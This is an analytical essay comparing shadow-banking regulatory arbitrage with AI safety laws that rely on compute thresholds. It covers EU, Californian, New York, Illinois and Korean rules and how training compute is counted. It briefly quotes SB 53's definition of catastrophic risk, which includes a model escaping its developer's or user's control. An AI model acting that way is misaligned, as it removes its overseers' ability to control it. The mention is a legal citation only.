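# Shadow banking lessons for AI rules based on compute thresholds, model definitions or lists of developers

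## Background: shadow banking, training compute and regulatory lines

Shadow banking is bank-like lending and funding done outside the rules that apply to banks. The economist Paul McCulley coined the term in 2007. It covers money market funds, finance companies, some hedge funds, and various special-purpose companies that banks set up. Some of this business moved out of banks because regulation made it more expensive to do there, and some developed outside them for other reasons.

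AI safety law now has similar boundaries. Many AI rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, to models that fit a statutory definition, or to particular developers. The limit of what a set of rules covers is its regulatory perimeter, and legal scholars have begun to study what might happen just outside it in AI. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, argues that governments competing over the technology will have to trade off a patchwork of conflicting national rules against regulatory arbitrage, which means changing the form or place of an activity to get lighter rules while keeping its economic substance. Lancieri's historical examples come from competition policy, privacy, intellectual property and cloud computing. Banking adds a case in which economists could estimate how much firms saved by moving activities outside the perimeter, and who paid when those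 activities failed.

### Why banks have special rules

A bank takes deposits that customers can withdraw at any time and lends the money out for years, which economists call maturity transformation. This makes credit cheaper but leaves the bank fragile. If enough depositors want their money at once, the bank has to sell long-term loans at whatever price it can get. Every depositor knows this, so each has a reason to withdraw before the others, and the resulting rush of withdrawals is called a run. Bank failures can do wide damage to the rest of the economy, so governments chose to protect banks with the two public backstops described in *Shadow Banking* (Pozsar, Adrian and colleagues, 2010): deposit insurance and the right to borrow from the central bank.

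Capital rules are the other side of that bargain. A bank's capital is roughly the owners' money in the business, and it absorbs losses first. A bank that funds $100 of loans with $8 of capital and $92 of borrowed money can lose $8 before its depositors and other lenders lose anything. Without a required minimum, owners would tend to put in less, because they keep the profits of good years but do not bear the full cost that a collapse imposes on other banks and businesses. Public guarantees strengthen this tendency. Regulators therefore set a minimum, which before the 2008 crisis was about 8% of the value of an ordinary loan, with less required for safer assets.

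Shadow banks, as Pozsar and colleagues define them, do the same kind of transformation without explicit access to the public backstops. Their gross liabilities in the United States were nearly $22 trillion in June 2007, compared with about $14 trillion for banks, though the gross figure counts some money more than once as it passes along a chain of firms. Officials now prefer the term "nonbank financial intermediation". The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, puts the whole sector, including pension funds and insurers, at 51% of the world's financial assets in its *Global Monitoring Report on Nonbank Financial Intermediation 2025* (2025). The report's narrower measure, which covers activities with bank-like risks, is $76.3 trillion.

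### A worked example: the commercial paper conduit

An asset-backed commercial paper conduit is a company whose only business is to hold financial assets. A sponsor, usually a large bank, sets it up and manages it. The conduit buys loans or securities that run for three to five years and pays for them by selling commercial paper, a form of short-term debt that in this case is mostly due within 30 days. When the paper falls due, the conduit sells new paper to repay the old. The main buyers are money market funds looking for something about as safe as a deposit. Because the conduit funds longer-term assets with short-term debt, as a bank does, it can also suffer a run.

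Money market funds had little reason to trust a shell company, so the sponsoring bank promised to buy back the conduit's maturing paper at full value if the conduit could not refinance it. The capital treatment depended on how the bank worded this promise. *Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) analyses data on the conduits that the rating agency Moody's covered from 2001 to 2009. Under a *credit guarantee*, the bank paid regardless of what the conduit's assets were worth. US regulators treated this as equivalent to holding the loans and required full capital. Under a *liquidity guarantee*, the bank paid only if the assets were not in default. Regulators took this to cover a temporary shortage of cash while investors kept the risk of bad loans, so they required no capital for it.

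Banks then defined "default" by slow-moving measures such as the share of borrowers behind on their payments. Paper that matured in days or weeks would almost always come due before the assets met that definition, so in practice the liquidity guarantee covered bad loans too.

After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, having hidden its debts in similar vehicles, US accounting standard-setters moved to bring conduits back onto banks' published balance sheets. But bank regulators let banks permanently exclude conduit assets from the total used to calculate required capital, as the Federal Reserve announced in *Agencies Issue Final Rule on Capital Requirements for Asset-Backed Commercial Paper Programs* (2004). For an eligible liquidity line of one year or less, banks had to count 10% of the amount. At an 8% capital requirement, a $100 line therefore required $0.80 of capital.

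| Where $100 of ordinary loans sits | Share of the full charge | Capital required |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On the bank's balance sheet | 100% | $8.00 |
| In a conduit, with a credit guarantee | 100% | $8.00 |
| In a conduit, with a liquidity line of a year or less, US rules before September 30, 2004 | 0% | $0.00 |
| The same, US rules after that date | 10% | $0.80 |
| In a conduit, with an eligible liquidity line of more than a year, US rules | 50% | $4.00 |
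| In a conduit, with a liquidity guarantee, under the later Basel II standardised rules | 20% | $1.60 |

Conduit paper outstanding grew from $650 billion in January 2004 to $1.3 trillion in July 2007, when it was the largest money market instrument in the United States. On August 9, 2007, the French bank BNP Paribas halted withdrawals from three funds that held mortgage securities. Within a day, the interest rate on overnight conduit paper jumped from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points above the Federal Reserve's benchmark rate. Buyers stopped renewing their paper, and by December the market had shrunk to $833 billion.

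Most of those buyers got their money back. Acharya and colleagues found that 97.5% of the paper did not default, and that no paper under a credit or liquidity guarantee defaulted. Sponsors lost an estimated $68 billion to $204 billion, while outside investors lost $1.7 billion to $5.2 billion. Loss rates on conduit assets were not public, so the low and high estimates assume rates of 5% and 15%. The split between sponsors and investors is much more certain than the totals, because it follows from which conduits actually defaulted. The exposure ruined some sponsors. The German regional bank Sachsen Landesbank backed $12.5 billion of paper with $1.3 billion of capital, and it needed a bailout eight days after the BNP Paribas announcement.

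### Three conditions for migration

Migration is the movement of an activity across the perimeter because of the rule. The conduit example suggests three conditions for it.

1. **A regulatory cost gap**, meaning that the same activity costs more inside the perimeter than outside. Acharya and colleagues made a rough estimate for conduits. If owners expect about 5 percentage points a year more on their money than lenders do, then 8% of capital costs an extra 0.4% a year, or 40 cents on every $100 of loans. Conduits earned their sponsors about 10 cents on every $100. With full capital behind them they would have lost about 30 cents, so the business existed only because of the gap. Sachsen's case makes plain that 8% would not have covered every loss. But a full charge would probably have stopped banks from setting up most conduits in the first place.

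2. **A close substitute outside the perimeter.** The borrower got the same loan either way. The saver got highly rated paper that matured in weeks, which a money market fund could treat as nearly cash. Had either side found the outside version clearly worse, the 40 cents might not have been enough to move them.

3. **A continuing link to the regulated core.** The conduit's paper was a good substitute largely because a regulated bank stood behind it, and through the same guarantee the losses came back. This is the loosest of the conditions, since about a quarter of the paper at the start of 2007 carried weaker guarantees and still found buyers. It did worse in the run, though. Of the paper whose issuers could postpone repayment, 7.4% ended in default, and of the paper from structured investment vehicles (conduits that also issued longer-term debt without a guarantee), 16.6%.

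The general version of this is the boundary problem. Goodhart (2008), in *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation*, argued that effective regulation will penalise firms inside the perimeter relative to those just outside it, and that business will then move outside. Moving the perimeter does not solve the problem, because business can move outside the new one too.

In *The fundamental principles of financial regulation*, Brunnermeier, Crockett, Goodhart and colleagues (2009) also observe that regulated firms protect themselves by opening connected operations on the unregulated side of the line, as the banks did with conduits, and that when a rule starts to apply at a certain size, activity clusters just below that size. They suggest that a supervisor who finds no one trying to avoid a rule should wonder whether it is having any effect.

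### Migration and drift

Activity can also end up outside the perimeter through drift, which has causes unrelated to the rule, such as cheaper technology or a change in what customers want. In 2024 the world's nonbank sector grew by 9.4% and its banks by 4.7%. The Financial Stability Board (2025) attributed the nonbank growth partly to investors' appetite for risk and to rising asset prices. In equity funds, higher share valuations accounted for more than 85% of the increase in assets, and that part of the growth was not a flight from bank regulation.

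Migration and drift often occur together. A New York Fed press release on a later version of the study by Pozsar and colleagues describes both. Tighter standards for banks were likely to raise the returns to shadow banking (migration), while large pools of institutional cash tended to form outside the banking system anyway (drift). They need different remedies. Narrowing the cost gap should slow migration but will do little about drift, where the rule-maker has to move the line or accept that it now covers less.

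The most obvious evidence that capital rules drove the growth of conduits is timing. Growth stalled in late 2001, when the accounting review began, and picked up again in late 2004, after the exemption. Timing alone is weak evidence, because those later years were also a credit boom. But the growth in liquidity-guaranteed paper came from commercial banks, which faced the strictest capital rules, and Acharya and colleagues saw no such rise among structured finance companies or mortgage originators. Spain and Portugal required banks to hold full capital against conduit assets, and their banks sponsored no conduits.

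The most telling evidence is that banks with less equity relative to their total assets made more use of liquidity guarantees. There was no such relationship for credit guarantees, which gave investors nearly the same protection but did not reduce the capital banks had to hold. If banks had wanted conduits only as investments, the type of guarantee should not have mattered so much.

### How developers train a model

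The AI models discussed here are networks of simple processing units, and their *weights* are the numbers that set the strength of the connections between units. In training, the developer feeds the model examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly wherever the output is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides training into two stages. In *pre-training*, the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. *Post-training* then refines the model for particular uses, with less computation and much more human labour.

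Engineers count this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are elementary calculations such as multiplications. Chip makers use a similar abbreviation for operations per second, a measure of speed. A model's *training compute* is the total number of operations used to produce it. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A single chip doing a thousand trillion operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to perform that many.

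*Fine-tuning* means training an existing model further, for instance on a large collection of radiological images, to change what it does. It is one of the main post-training techniques, and people other than the original developer can do it. Someone who changes a model that another party first developed is a *downstream modifier*.

*Distillation* means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller and gains part of the teacher's ability without repeating the teacher's training. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model. Distillation needs an existing teacher, so it cannot by itself advance the frontier. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it can speed the spread of advanced capabilities, including those of models whose developers keep the weights private.

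*Inference* means running a trained model, for example to answer a user's question. More computation at this stage can also improve results, as in "reasoning" systems, which work through long intermediate steps before they answer. A count of training compute does not include the computation used for inference.

A developer can keep a model's weights (its trained parameters) on its own servers and sell access, or it can publish them as an *open-weight model* that anyone can download and run. Outside researchers and smaller firms benefit a great deal from such releases. But the developer cannot recall the model afterwards, and users can strip out its safeguards more easily and run it where nobody is monitoring.

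### The lines AI rules draw

Rule-makers presumably want to regulate the models that can do the most harm. Harm is hard to measure in advance, so they use a proxy to decide who is covered. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a good threshold as a compromise between what ought to attract scrutiny and what is practical to measure.

One way to decide which AI models to regulate is to set a *compute threshold*, an amount of training compute above which legal duties, or a legal presumption, apply. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used 10²⁶. The reasoning is that models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, so a threshold can identify models for closer inspection. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) supports such thresholds but acknowledges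 that they are imprecise. Choosing the number also requires judgement. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, point out that a low threshold provides a margin of safety but burdens developers whose models turn out to be harmless.

A statute can also draw the line by definition, describing the kind of model it covers and leaving developers, regulators and eventually courts to decide which models fit. The term "frontier model" generally means a model among the most capable available, but in a statute it means whatever that statute's definition covers, often with a compute figure built in. Bank regulators relied on a definition when they separated liquidity guarantees from credit guarantees, and banks wrote contracts that met its wording but left them with the risk it was supposed to exclude.

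Rules can also apply to named developers, either because an authority has chosen them or because they have signed up themselves. Much of AI risk management is still voluntary. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated documents describing how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. A rule based on a list of developers requires no measurement of their models, but it does not cover a new developer, however capable its model, until that developer's name is added.

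## What current AI rules cover and whom they leave out

By December 2026 the European Union, South Korea and three US states had enacted laws that use training compute to decide which AI models are subject to special duties. The European, Korean and Californian laws are in force, and New York's and Illinois's take effect on January 1, 2027.

| Law | Trigger | Who is bound | Main duties | Date in force |
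| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | More than 10²³ FLOP and able to generate language, images or video (indicative only) | Providers that place the model on the EU market | Technical documentation, copyright policy, public summary of training content | August 2, 2025 (fines possible from August 2, 2026) |
| EU AI Act: systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ FLOP (a presumption), or designation by the Commission | The same providers | The duties above, plus model evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | The same dates |
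| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Anyone who trains such a model or starts to; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue, affiliates included | Transparency reports, incident reports within 15 days; large developers also publish a risk framework | January 1, 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | More than 10²⁶ operations | The same two tiers | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours; large developers also file with the state and pay for oversight | January 1, 2027 |
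| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | The same two tiers | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit of large developers | January 1, 2027 (framework and audit from January 1, 2028) |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10²⁶ FLOP, alongside criteria on technology and impact | Operators of "high-performance AI" | Identify, assess and reduce risks; run a risk management system | January 22, 2026 (fines mostly deferred for at least a year) |

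### The European Union

The lower of the AI Act's two compute figures, 10²³ FLOP, helps decide whether a model is "general-purpose". The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that developers use about this much compute to train a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset. The figure is only a guide, so the rules can exclude a narrow model above it and cover a versatile model below it. The guidelines that contain the figure do not bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Providers of general-purpose models must document how they built them and publish a summary of the training content, with exemptions for some open-source models.

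The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models and could do damage across the EU. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will. The provider must then test the model, including with deliberate attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

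For the first year, breaking these duties carried no penalties. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, test models itself, order changes, and make a provider restrict or withdraw a model, as it describes in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Its AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions, but it sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

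### California, New York and Illinois

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. A foundation model must have broad training data, general output and many possible uses, so a specialised model for designing proteins would probably fall outside the law however much compute its training used.

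The law is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control.

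Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A large frontier developer must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model. It must normally also send the state a summary every three months of the risks from using its models internally, including models it hasn't released.

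None of these rules sets a level of safety that a model has to reach. A large developer writes its own framework, and California can fine it for not following it, which gives the developer a reason to promise less. The rules' main purpose is to produce evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check their claims.

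The first version of New York's law set a different threshold from California's, requiring both 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million in compute costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations without enough detail. In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it into line with California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

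The amended text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* assigns oversight to an office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance supervisor. Large developers must file a statement naming their owners and a contact, and the office will publish a list of those that have filed. Universities doing academic research are exempt.

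Illinois became the first state to require an audit when Governor JB Pritzker signed its AI safety law on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The engrossed bill, which predates his signature, bars any financial interest between auditor and developer and any fee that depends on the audit's result (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). The auditor checks whether the company complied with the law's transparency and framework duties, a narrower question than whether its models are safe.

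All three laws require smaller frontier developers to publish transparency reports and report incidents, but the civil penalties for failing to do so apply only to large developers. A company with $400 million in revenue that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, for example, has these duties but would face no civil penalty for neglecting them.

### South Korea

South Korea's science ministry set the threshold for high-performance AI at 10²⁶ FLOP in a legislative notice, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* lists two more criteria: state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights.

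*South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reported that when the law took effect in January 2026, the Korean government believed no existing model, in Korea or abroad, met the criteria for its safety duties. The largest training runs had probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP by then, so either the ministry doubted the estimates of their compute or the models didn't meet the other criteria.

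### Federal proposals in the United States

The 10²⁶ figure comes from Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked. The three states copied its unit, "integer or floating-point operations", but not its separate threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act. It would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that this override could apply to the three state frontier laws.

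On July 23 the same two members and four colleagues introduced H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, which they had developed as part of that wider plan. It too would start at 10²⁶ operations. The *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office, explains that the upper tiers would depend on how much a developer and its affiliates had spent on AI development over the previous 36 months. A company with little revenue and a very large training budget could therefore face the heavier federal duties but not the heavier state ones. According to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), the largest developers would have to hire licensed outside verifiers, and officials could adjust the thresholds by rule.

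The bill went to two House committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by early September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17.

### Why legislators chose compute

A model's capabilities can't be tested until the developer has trained it, and the number of users is known only after release. But a developer can estimate training compute in advance, because it has to arrange for the chips before it starts. If each chip performs a thousand trillion operations a second, 40,000 of them take about a month to reach 10²⁶ operations, so a company planning such a run knows roughly how much compute it will use.

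Compute is also harder to dispute than a model's capabilities. A developer and a regulator can disagree for years over whether a model makes bioweapons easier to build, but they have less room to disagree over how many chips ran for how long, although the counting rules leave some. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to look for these same qualities when it reviews the law's definitions each year. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

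A high compute threshold spares small firms, which can rarely afford a training run that crosses it. The California Legislature wanted to track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that new legislation may then be needed.

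Heim and Koessler make the fullest case for compute. They argue that it is currently the best single measure for identifying general-purpose models that deserve a regulator's attention, because it correlates with capability and risk, can be expressed as a number, is available early and allows outside verification. But they want it used only as a first filter. Crossing the threshold should lead to notification and closer study of the model, such as evaluations and risk assessments. The results of that study should determine which precautions the developer has to take, because compute alone is too crude a measure for that decision.

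If a harmless model crosses the compute threshold, closer study can clear it with modest effort. A dangerous model below the threshold never gets that study unless the law has some other way to bring it in. The case for using compute as a filter therefore depends on dangerous models rarely falling below the threshold, and on rule-makers noticing when that changes.

### Presumptions and fixed limits

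In the EU, once a model crosses 10²⁵ FLOP, it is up to the provider to argue that the systemic-risk duties should not apply. When the provider notifies the Commission, it can present evidence that its model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced ones. If the Commission agrees, the duties end when it informs the provider. If it disagrees, they apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold, so a provider that waits for the answer before complying takes a risk. The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic-risk model if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

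In the three American states, the compute threshold fixes the law's scope. A foundation model trained with 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations is a frontier model and one trained with 9 × 10²⁵ is not, regardless of how capable either is. Developers cannot argue for an exemption, and state officials cannot add a particular model. Only the legislature can change the outcome, by amending the definition.

A fixed limit makes it easier for developers to plan, whether they want to comply with the rule or avoid it. The pre-2004 capital rule for conduits also set a fixed limit, and banks worded their guarantees to meet it. If the threshold is only a presumption, a developer gains less by staying just below it, because the regulator can still apply the rule to the model. How much less depends on whether the regulator finds out about the model and is willing to act.

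The two compute thresholds also differ by a factor of ten. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to carry systemic-risk duties in Europe but is not a frontier model in California, New York or Illinois.

### The regulatory cost gap

For conduits, the regulatory cost gap was about four times what the sponsor earned. The AI statutes don't specify what compliance costs, so a comparable estimate for AI has to start from assumptions.

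Suppose a large developer employs ten people full-time on these duties at $500,000 each per year, and pays outside evaluators and auditors another $2 million. The total of $7 million a year is 1.4% of revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold, and 0.035% for a company with $20 billion in revenue. The staffing and fee figures are guesses, but doubling them would not change the pattern. Unlike a bank's capital charge, which grew with every loan the bank made, most of these duties cost about the same however much the developer earns.

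The true gap is smaller because it excludes what the developer would have spent anyway. The California Legislature found that the major developers had already voluntarily adopted published safety frameworks, and SB 53 lets a developer include its transparency report in the technical documentation it releases with a model. Much of the work done for one state's law also counts toward the others, since the three state laws are similar enough that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard.

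Penalties also affect the gap, since a developer that cared only about money would weigh the cost of complying against the likely cost of getting caught.

| Law | Maximum fine | For a company with 500 million in annual revenue (local currency for the EU, dollars for the states) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | 3% |
| California | $1 million per violation | 0.2% per violation |
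| New York and Illinois | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | 0.2%, then 0.6% |
| South Korea | 30 million won (about $20,300), only after the company ignores a corrective order | Negligible |

Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the European ceiling on fines, which would be €600 million for a company with €20 billion in turnover. California's limit for the same company would still be $1 million per violation. A company can commit several violations, and a public lawsuit from the attorney general would hurt it in other ways, but the American fines alone would not make a giant developer spend much on compliance.

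On these numbers, a large developer has little financial reason to redesign a model just to stay under 10²⁶. If capable models appear below that line in the next year or two, drift is a more likely explanation than migration, although migration is more plausible among companies close to the $500 million mark. The European rules could give even the largest developers a stronger motive, because the Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model from the market, and losing European sales of one major release could cost far more than a compliance team.

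## How training compute is counted

Developers can estimate training compute from a model's design or from the chips used to train it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept either method. Both methods will place a model that is far from a threshold on the same side of it, but they can disagree about a model close to the threshold. For such a model, the result can depend even more on which activities count as training.

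### Counting from the design

A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. In training, the model predicts a token (the forward pass), and the algorithm then works back through the network to find out how to adjust each weight (the backward pass). For each token, the forward pass takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass takes about four. This gives a simple formula for a *dense* model, which uses all its parameters for every token:

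training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

With 200 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens, that is 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

A token counts each time the model trains on it. One model in the Commission's examples trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, which counts as about 10 trillion tokens. Another has 1 billion parameters but took 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train, almost nine times as much as a model with 3.8 billion parameters. The formula leaves out the work of relating the tokens in a passage to each other. That work becomes significant when passages are very long, so the Commission limits the formula to models for which that work is negligible.

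A *mixture-of-experts* model, unlike a dense one, contains many sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token, so the formula should count only the *active* parameters. Suppose a developer trains a model with a trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active for any one token, on 30 trillion tokens. The correct count is 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Using the total number of parameters would give 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above California's threshold.

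An earlier draft of the guidelines, the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines* (2025), used active parameters in the formula. The final version uses total parameters but restricts the formula to dense models, for which the two numbers are the same. Providers of mixture-of-experts models have to count the operations in each pass, and that count should again depend on the active parameters.

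### Counting from the chips

The second method uses records of the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the average share of their peak speed that the chips achieve. It is below 100% because chips spend some of their time waiting for data or for each other. If 20,000 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second run at 40% utilisation for 60 days (about 5.2 million seconds), they perform about 4.1 × 10²⁵ operations. At the same utilisation, 40,000 of these chips would need about ten weeks to reach 10²⁶ operations, compared with a month at full speed.

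If the two calculations described the same run, the second result would be 15% higher. One possible reason is recomputation. Developers often save memory by deleting intermediate results and calculating them again when needed. The hardware method may count this work twice, depending on how the developer measures utilisation. The Commission excludes the repeated work because its only purpose is to save memory.

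All operations count equally, whatever the precision of the numbers. But chips are often about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, so a developer who estimates compute from the peak speed for the wrong precision can be off by a factor of two.

### What counts as training

When EU legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90–99% of total training compute, according to *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* by the research organisation Epoch AI. It therefore hardly mattered whether rules counted the rest. Developers now rely much more on other methods. One is *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and the algorithm adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely. Another is *synthetic data*, training material that a model has generated. Epoch AI argues that regulations often fail to count this work, even though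 it can use a lot of compute and make models more capable.

The Commission's general rule is that a provider should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. Under the much shorter rule in California's SB 53, the count "shall include" the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* recommends a third method. The Forum is an association of large AI developers, so its members would do the counting.

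| Activity | EU guidelines, for the 10²⁵ line | California, SB 53 | Frontier Model Forum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-training | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes | No explicit rule |
| Generating private synthetic data | Yes, including rejected samples | No explicit rule | No explicit rule |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly available | No | No explicit rule | No explicit rule |
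| Training the teacher, in distillation | No | No explicit rule | No explicit rule |
| Abandoned experiments and branches | No, if only people learned from them | No explicit rule | No |
| Training models that the developer then merges | Yes | No explicit rule | Yes, if the developer trains the merged model further |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No | No explicit rule | No explicit rule |
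| Recomputation to save memory | No | No explicit rule | No |

The Commission published its guidelines on July 18, 2025, and they still seem to be current. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates them to 2026 but describes the same 10²³ criterion, so the law firm probably got the year wrong.

Only compute that directly contributes to changing the model's weights counts toward the EU's lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP. This can exclude a large share of the compute used in reinforcement learning, where a model generates attempts at a task and then trains on them. Generating one token of an attempt takes about two operations per active parameter, and training on that token takes about six more. Counting only the training therefore misses about a quarter of the compute, and more if the developer discards most of the attempts. The broader rule for the 10²⁵ threshold appears to include generating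 the attempts, but it does not include training a reward model, a separate model that scores them.

Under the EU rule, compute from a failed run counts if the developer starts the next run from the failed run's weights, but not if it starts from scratch and reuses only what it learned, such as better settings. Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer when it has "initiated the training" of a model for which it intends to use enough compute, so a run it abandons early could still bring it under the law.

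The guidelines do not cover how to count shared training compute when models are merged. Suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, fine-tunes two copies of it in different ways, and averages their weights. The merged model exceeds the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP only if the original training is counted once for each copy. Counting it once in total seems more sensible, since the developer did that training only once.

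The count leaves out safety tests, so it doesn't give developers close to the threshold a reason to test less. But training a model to refuse dangerous requests does count, because it changes the weights. This gives those developers a reason to do less safety training, though probably a weak one, since such training is usually a small part of the total compute.

### One student under three conventions

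Distillation shows how much the counting rules can matter. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a student model on data generated by a larger teacher model. Generating the data took 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and training the teacher took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

| What counts | Total | Above the EU's 10²⁵ line? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The student's own training | 0.8 × 10²⁵ | No |
| That plus generating the data | 1.12 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
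| Both plus training the teacher | 6.12 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

The Commission uses the second convention if the data is private, so this student is presumed to pose systemic risk. If the data is publicly available, the Commission uses the first, because synthetic text on the internet can be impossible to tell apart from other text. The developer could therefore bring the student below the threshold by publishing its dataset, without changing the student's abilities. Banks did something similar with the wording of their liquidity guarantees. The drawback of publishing is that competitors could train on the data too.

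There are practical reasons to leave out the teacher's training. One teacher can have hundreds of students, and adding 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to each would put all of them over the threshold, including small ones that learned only a narrow skill. The student's developer may also not know how much compute another company used to train the teacher. But part of the student's ability comes from that training, so a count that leaves it out will make some students look less capable than they are.

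The guidelines are less clear about a company that distils its own model. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, concludes that the compute used to train the original model, the teacher, still matters, so a smaller version of a general-purpose model is also general-purpose. This appears to conflict with the annex to the guidelines, which excludes the teacher's training compute even when the teacher and the student are legally the same model. But the main text mentions distillation as one of the techniques that make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins, and it treats a provider's later work on a model as part of that model. The student could therefore have the same legal status as the teacher even if the provider leaves the teacher's compute out of its count.

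SB 53 does not mention teachers or synthetic data. The activities it lists are all forms of training the model itself, so the first convention is the most natural reading, although the word "include" leaves a court some room to add to the list. The choice of convention makes no difference in this example because all three totals are below California's 10²⁶ figure, but it would if the teacher's training had taken more than 10²⁶. The Frontier Model Forum's method has no explicit rule on teachers either, but it treats separately trained models as one only if the developer also trains them together, which suggests leaving out the teacher's compute.

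### Errors near the line

Even with clear rules, training compute figures are estimates. The Commission lets providers use any method that, in their best judgement, is accurate to within 30%. The Frontier Model Forum accepts shortcuts that together change the total by less than 5%, and the AI Office's draft had a similar 5% rule.

A provider that honestly estimates 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could, within the 30% margin, have used 1.04 × 10²⁵. A model above the 10²⁵ threshold could have an estimate as low as about 7.7 × 10²⁴, and a model below it could have one as high as 1.4 × 10²⁵. The legal presumption depends on the actual amount, so an honest mistake does not exempt the model, though it would presumably help the provider argue for a lower fine.

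A provider can also try both formulas and choose the lower result. If the results differ by 15%, a model's training compute could be 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP when calculated from its design and just over 10²⁵ when calculated from the chip records. The provider has to document its assumptions, which makes it harder to choose a method just to get a lower number.
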